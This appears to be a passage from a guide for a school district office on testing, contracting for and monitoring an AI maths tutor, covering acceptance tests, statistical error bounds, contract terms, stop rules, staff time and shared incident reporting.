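Teachers separately record serious errors, which the office defines as replies that teach a false method or could put a pupil in danger. Two teachers should mark some of the same replies to check whether they understand the questions the same way.

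A second, smaller set covers situations that are rare in exercise books. Teachers might write 40 scenarios in which they play a pupil who demands the answer five times, claims to be the teacher, or mentions being beaten at home. They should try each one several times, because the tutor may answer well one time and badly the next.

The office must write down the pass mark before anyone sees a reply. It might require 255 of the 300 replies to meet all four criteria, with at least 80 per cent in each language, no dangerous replies in either set and at most one false method among the 300. Without a pass mark, an official who had already announced the project could decide that a tutor scoring 240, or 80 per cent, was good enough.

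### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the teachers find no serious errors at all. The true rate may still be above zero, because the test may have missed the bad conversations by luck. If the tutor makes a serious error in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly drawn conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

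This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, a test would come back with no errors less than one time in 20. For all but very small tests, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies the bound to a district whose pupils have 10,000 conversations with the tutor each month.

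| Random cases, all clean | Upper bound on the rate of serious errors | Bad conversations a month that would still fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |

A clean test of 50 cases therefore doesn't rule out 580 serious errors a month. The real number is probably much lower, and may be zero, but the test can't show that. The playbook's minimum is still useful for finding common faults. If the tutor goes wrong in one conversation in ten, a random test of 50 cases will almost certainly catch the fault, and a test of 30 will catch it 96 per cent of the time. But if the tutor goes wrong in only one conversation in 50, a test of 50 cases will miss the fault 36 per cent of the time.

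If the vendor fixes the problems the teachers find and tries again, the office should use new questions and limit the number of attempts. A tutor that makes serious errors in 2 per cent of conversations has a 36 per cent chance of passing one test of 50 cases, but a 74 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, even if the fixes don't lower its error rate.

Allowing no errors can also be too strict when the test is large. A very good tutor that teaches a false method in one conversation in 1,000 would fail a 300-case test that allows no errors about a quarter of the time. If the office allows one error, the same tutor passes 96 per cent of the time. A tutor with an error rate of 2 per cent would still pass less than 2 per cent of the time, so the office loses little protection. The bound is looser, however, because one error in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6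 per cent.

The result for the whole district may also hide poor performance in one language. If only 30 of the 300 mistakes are in the district's smaller language, and none of the 30 replies contains a serious error, the bound for that language is 9.5 per cent. To lower it, teachers would need to draw extra exercise books from the schools that use that language. The bound also assumes that teachers notice every serious error. If they miss a third of them, a test of 300 cases in which they find none supports a bound of 1.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

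### Why hand-picked questions don't support the bound

The formula works only if the test cases are a random draw from the conversations that pupils will actually have, and questions that teachers choose themselves are not a random draw. They may be harder than usual, because teachers want to catch the tutor out, or easier, because teachers write clearly and spell correctly. If the questions are too easy, the true error rate could be above the bound, and the score would not show it. Hand-picked questions also tend to resemble one another. Ten versions of the same fractions problem test for one kind of mistake, so they are much less informative than ten different problems. Similarly, asking the same 50 questions six times does not count as testing 300 cases.

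Choosing exercise books at random solves part of the problem, because the mistakes will then be representative of last term's written work. But pupils will type differently from how they write, ask follow-up questions and wander off the subject. The office can get a proper random sample only from real conversations, so it needs a pilot. It could let a few hundred pupils in several schools use the tutor for a month, then draw 300 conversations at random from the logs. These would support the 1 per cent bound, as long as the other schools use the tutor in much the same way and the vendor doesn't change it. *SAFE AI*, the framework for humanitarian organisations, also recommends starting with a small pilot.

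The hand-picked questions are still necessary because random samples often miss rare situations. If pupils mention violence at home in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including one. Teachers can type in such a message on the first morning and see how the tutor responds, although they won't learn how often pupils will raise the subject.

### Contract terms and what they protect

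The vendor can change the tutor after the test, so the office needs some written promises before the pilot ends, while it can still withdraw.

| Term | What the office could ask for | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Named version | The version of the tutor and the exact underlying model | The link between the test and what pupils use |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of a new model, new instructions or new filters | Time to test before pupils are affected |
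| Right to retest | Early access to the new version, and use of the old one until the new one passes | Pupils, who would otherwise be the first testers |
| Right to audit | Access to test records and complaints for the office or someone it appoints | The ability to find the cause of a fault |
| Access to logs | Conversations with dates and version numbers, but without names | Random samples and investigations |
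| Incident reporting | Word within two days of any dangerous fault, including one found by another customer | Pupils here, when the harm happened elsewhere |
| Data return | Pupils' records in a common format, then deletion by the vendor | Privacy, and pupils' progress if the office changes product |
| Exit | The right to stop at any time without a penalty | The decision to switch off |

A model's name may not identify its version, because a company can release several versions under one name. In January 2025 NeGD (2025), an Indian government body for digital services, published changes to a tender for a chatbot. The tender listed acceptable models by names such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and a bidder asked whether it required a specific version of each. Brazil's template asks agencies to identify the version of any outside model and to state who authorises updates and how they document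 them, so an agency that fills it in has to appoint someone to approve updates before the first one arrives.

The contract also has to define which changes the vendor must report. Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) define a "substantial modification" as a change after delivery that affects whether the system meets the contract's requirements or that alters its intended purpose. The education office could use this definition to settle who pays for the retest, but it should ask for notice of every change of model, instructions or filters. A vendor may honestly regard a new underlying model as routine and discover only later that it explains fractions worse in the local language.

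Exit terms matter even when the tutor is free, as this one is for the first year. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) warns buyers about contracts of five years or more with no way out, renewal dates hidden in the small print, and vendors that own the buyer's data. It recommends a short first contract, with renewal dependent on performance. The office should therefore get the second-year price in writing now, and the contract should end unless the office renews it. The paper also warns about a single round of training with no provision for staff turnover. A district where teachers move every year would soon have classrooms where nobody had learned to use the tutor.

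### What happened when Chile made its terms compulsory

Chile is a high-income country, but poorer countries can learn from it because it required government buyers to use standard terms for AI projects. The rule lasted from December 2022 to December 2023, when the procurement agency, ChileCompra, withdrew the terms to adapt them to a new procurement law. *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the terms worked for an agency that decides appeals over medical leave. About 80 people there had handled some 200,000 claims in a year. The agency used the terms to hire one vendor to build a model to speed up claims and another to audit an existing model for mental-health claims.

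Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, thought the terms had made vendors analyse their systems' effects and document the results. Because of the terms, Moya had also spent time on bias and transparency despite deadlines, and had found it easier to persuade finance colleagues that these mattered. But Moya complained that the terms gave too much weight to price and too little to vendors' experience with complex AI projects. They also included no guidance on how staff should use a model's output. Moya worried that someone could use a good fairness score to argue for removing people from the decision altogether.

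A tender that adds price and quality scores together can select a worse tutor because it is cheaper. Suppose price counts for 60 points, with the cheapest bid receiving all 60, and quality counts for 40. One tutor costs $10,000 and meets the teachers' criteria in 50 per cent of replies, so it scores 60 for price and 20 for quality, or 80 in total. Another costs $16,000 and meets the criteria in 90 per cent of replies. It scores 37.5 for price and 36 for quality, or 73.5 in total, and loses to the tutor that fails the criteria in half its replies. The office can avoid this by making the acceptance test a condition of entry and comparing prices only among the tutors that pass.

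ChileCompra, Chile's public procurement agency, now offers advice instead of compulsory terms. Its March 2026 directive proposes clauses on algorithm audits, data-protection assessments and security, according to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026). Because the directive is so new, the OECD mainly lists expected results. A district office elsewhere could copy the clauses now, but voluntary clauses will help only buyers who know about them and have a vendor willing to sign.

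### When the vendor won't negotiate

Many vendors will offer a small district their standard terms and nothing else. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests that buyers of ready-made products compare the vendor's standard licence with their own requirements. It also warns that even a very strict contract is not a failsafe, and that unrealistic demands can make negotiations drag on or fail. The comparison is worth making even if the vendor refuses every change, because the office can fill some of the gaps itself:

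- If the vendor won't announce updates, the office can repeat a short test every month.
- If it won't provide logs, teachers can save the conversations of a few pupils chosen by lot in each lesson.
- If it won't promise to return or delete data, pupils can use numbers instead of names, and the school can keep the list that links them.
- If it won't share its own incident reports, the office can ask other districts what they have seen.

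The office can't make up for the lack of an exit clause in this way. A district that can't leave its contract is stuck with the product after a bad update, so it should refuse the product if the vendor insists on a long commitment.

### Monitoring that teachers can run

The pilot supports a claim about one month and one version of the tutor, so somebody has to keep checking conversations after it ends. The method can be simple. If pupils have 10,000 conversations a month, they have about 2,500 a week. A clerk picks a random number from 1 to 50, takes that conversation from the week's list, and then takes every 50th one after it. A teacher reads these 50 conversations with the same four questions as before. If the vendor doesn't change the tutor, six weeks without a failure amount to 300 cases and support the 1 per cent bound.

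If an update causes serious errors in 5 per cent of conversations, a week's sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 1 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent in the first week and 87 per cent over four weeks. Weekly reading is therefore likely to catch a sudden failure quickly, but may take several weeks to catch a small decline.

Reading pupils' conversations raises a privacy problem. In the Brazilian template's invented example, an analyst reviews 100 random conversations a week, yet the system doesn't store message content. No agency could do both as described. The education office would have to keep at least the sampled conversations for a few weeks, remove names and tell pupils and parents that teachers read some of them.

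Complaints can reveal problems that a sample will probably miss, such as a single frightening reply. Pupils need a way to complain that doesn't depend on the tutor, perhaps a named teacher, a paper box and a phone number that accepts messages in their own language. If complaints suddenly stop, the office should check that pupils are still using the tutor. Pupils seldom complain about false mathematics, because they would need to know the right method to notice the error. Teachers can help by marking a sheet whenever they correct something the tutor has taught. Fuletra and You report that Intelehealth, a non-profit that supports remote medical care, similarly treats how much doctors edit or override its AI's suggestions as a sign of the AI's quality and safety.

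### Stop rules and retests

A stop rule specifies in advance what will make the office suspend the tutor. Without one, staff have to argue about each incident while pupils continue to use the product, and the people who chose the tutor will find reasons to wait. The office might use these:

- **One dangerous reply**, such as telling a pupil to keep abuse secret: suspend the tutor in every school the same day.
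- **Two or more serious errors in a week's sample of 50:** suspend it until a retest.
- **An unannounced change of version:** return to the pilot schools only.
- **The same complaint from three schools:** investigate within a week, and suspend the tutor if nobody can explain it.

If the tutor's usual rate of serious errors is 0.5 per cent, the second rule will stop it by chance in about one week in 38, or roughly once a school year. If the rate jumps to 5 per cent, the rule has a 72 per cent chance of stopping the tutor within one week and a 92 per cent chance within two. A rule that stopped the tutor after one error would react faster, but it would suspend a tutor with the usual rate in more than one week in five, and teachers would soon ignore the rule.

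If the tutor is helping pupils, they lose that help when it is stopped, so the office should also write down the conditions for bringing it back. It could require the vendor to explain the fault, and the new version to pass the original hand-picked cases along with 50 new mistakes from exercise books. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) also treats repeated community concerns as grounds for reviewing a system and perhaps closing it down.

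ICTworks recommends treating any material change to a product as a possible reason to reopen its assessment. After an ordinary update, the education office could have a teacher run just the 40 hand-picked cases and 50 random mistakes instead of repeating the whole acceptance test. If the new version does clearly worse than the old one on the same questions, the office can run the full test before going further.

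### How much staff time this takes

Organisations that test their own AI products seldom publish how many hours this takes. Those that Fuletra and You interviewed described expert review as slow, costly and hard to expand, but unavoidable where mistakes are dangerous. At Intelehealth, doctors used to review most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Intelehealth is now starting to use AI graders trained on the doctors' judgements, which is possible only because the doctors had already reviewed so much of the AI's output.

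Software specialists give a lower figure. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that one expert who knows the users spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 replies after each significant change. That allows 36 to 90 seconds per reply, which is probably too little for a teacher reading a whole conversation in two languages.

A more cautious estimate for the education office allows three minutes to find and copy each mistake and two minutes to mark each reply.

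| Task | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Collect 300 mistakes from exercise books | 15 hours |
| Two teachers mark all 300 replies | 20 hours |
| Write and try 40 hand-picked cases | 10 hours |
| Read 50 conversations a week for 36 weeks | 60 hours |
| Four short retests of 90 cases after updates | 12 hours |
| **Total in the first year** | **117 hours** |

At $6 an hour, the work would cost about $700, which is small compared with a contract for a whole district. The main difficulty is finding the hours, because the teachers who would do the work already have full timetables. The office has to release them from other duties or pay them extra. If it can spare only 30 hours a year, it should write the hand-picked cases, read ten conversations a week and use the tutor in fewer schools.

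### Buying together and sharing incidents

Ten districts that want the same AI tutor can together ask for terms a vendor would refuse any one of them. One district, or the ministry, can hold the contract and negotiate notice of version changes and access to logs for all ten. Larger bodies already buy AI on behalf of others. In February 2026 the Organisation of Ibero-American States (OEI) sought bids for an AI pilot for the authority that oversees schools in Chile, one of four countries involved. OEI's *Términos de referencia* (2026) include sections on responsible AI, reporting security incidents, and declaring and validating the software used.

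Offices first have to find out who else is buying the product. A national procurement agency could tell them, because it can see many contracts. For example, Colombia Compra Eficiente's *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) analyses the Colombian state's purchases of AI systems by sector.

Sharing what monitoring finds may help small buyers even more than sharing a contract. If an update introduces a serious error in one conversation in 500, a district that reads 50 conversations a week has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the error in any given week. If ten districts each read 50 and share the results, the chance that at least one sees it is 63 per cent. This works for faults that the districts have in common, such as a false method for dividing fractions. Detecting a fault in one district's language would still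 depend on the readers there.

A useful incident report can be short: the date, the version, the language, what the pupil wrote, what the tutor replied, whether anyone was harmed and what the school did. The reporter should remove anything that could identify the pupil. Software for keeping such records may become easier to find. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* announces a shared platform for logging changes to organisations' AI products and monitoring their performance, which is being developed with the non-profit Project Tech4Dev.

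Districts may be reluctant to report faults if they expect the ministry or the local newspaper to blame them for choosing the product. A teacher-training college could collect the reports and pass them on without naming the school. Districts should also check that the vendor's standard terms don't forbid sharing test results or examples of bad replies.

A joint contract, like a shared test, can spread one mistake to every buyer, so each district should keep the right to suspend the tutor in its own schools, even if the other nine are satisfied with it. A district that suspends the tutor may have the strictest teachers, or it may be the only one whose pupils write in a language that the tutor handles worse since the latest update.
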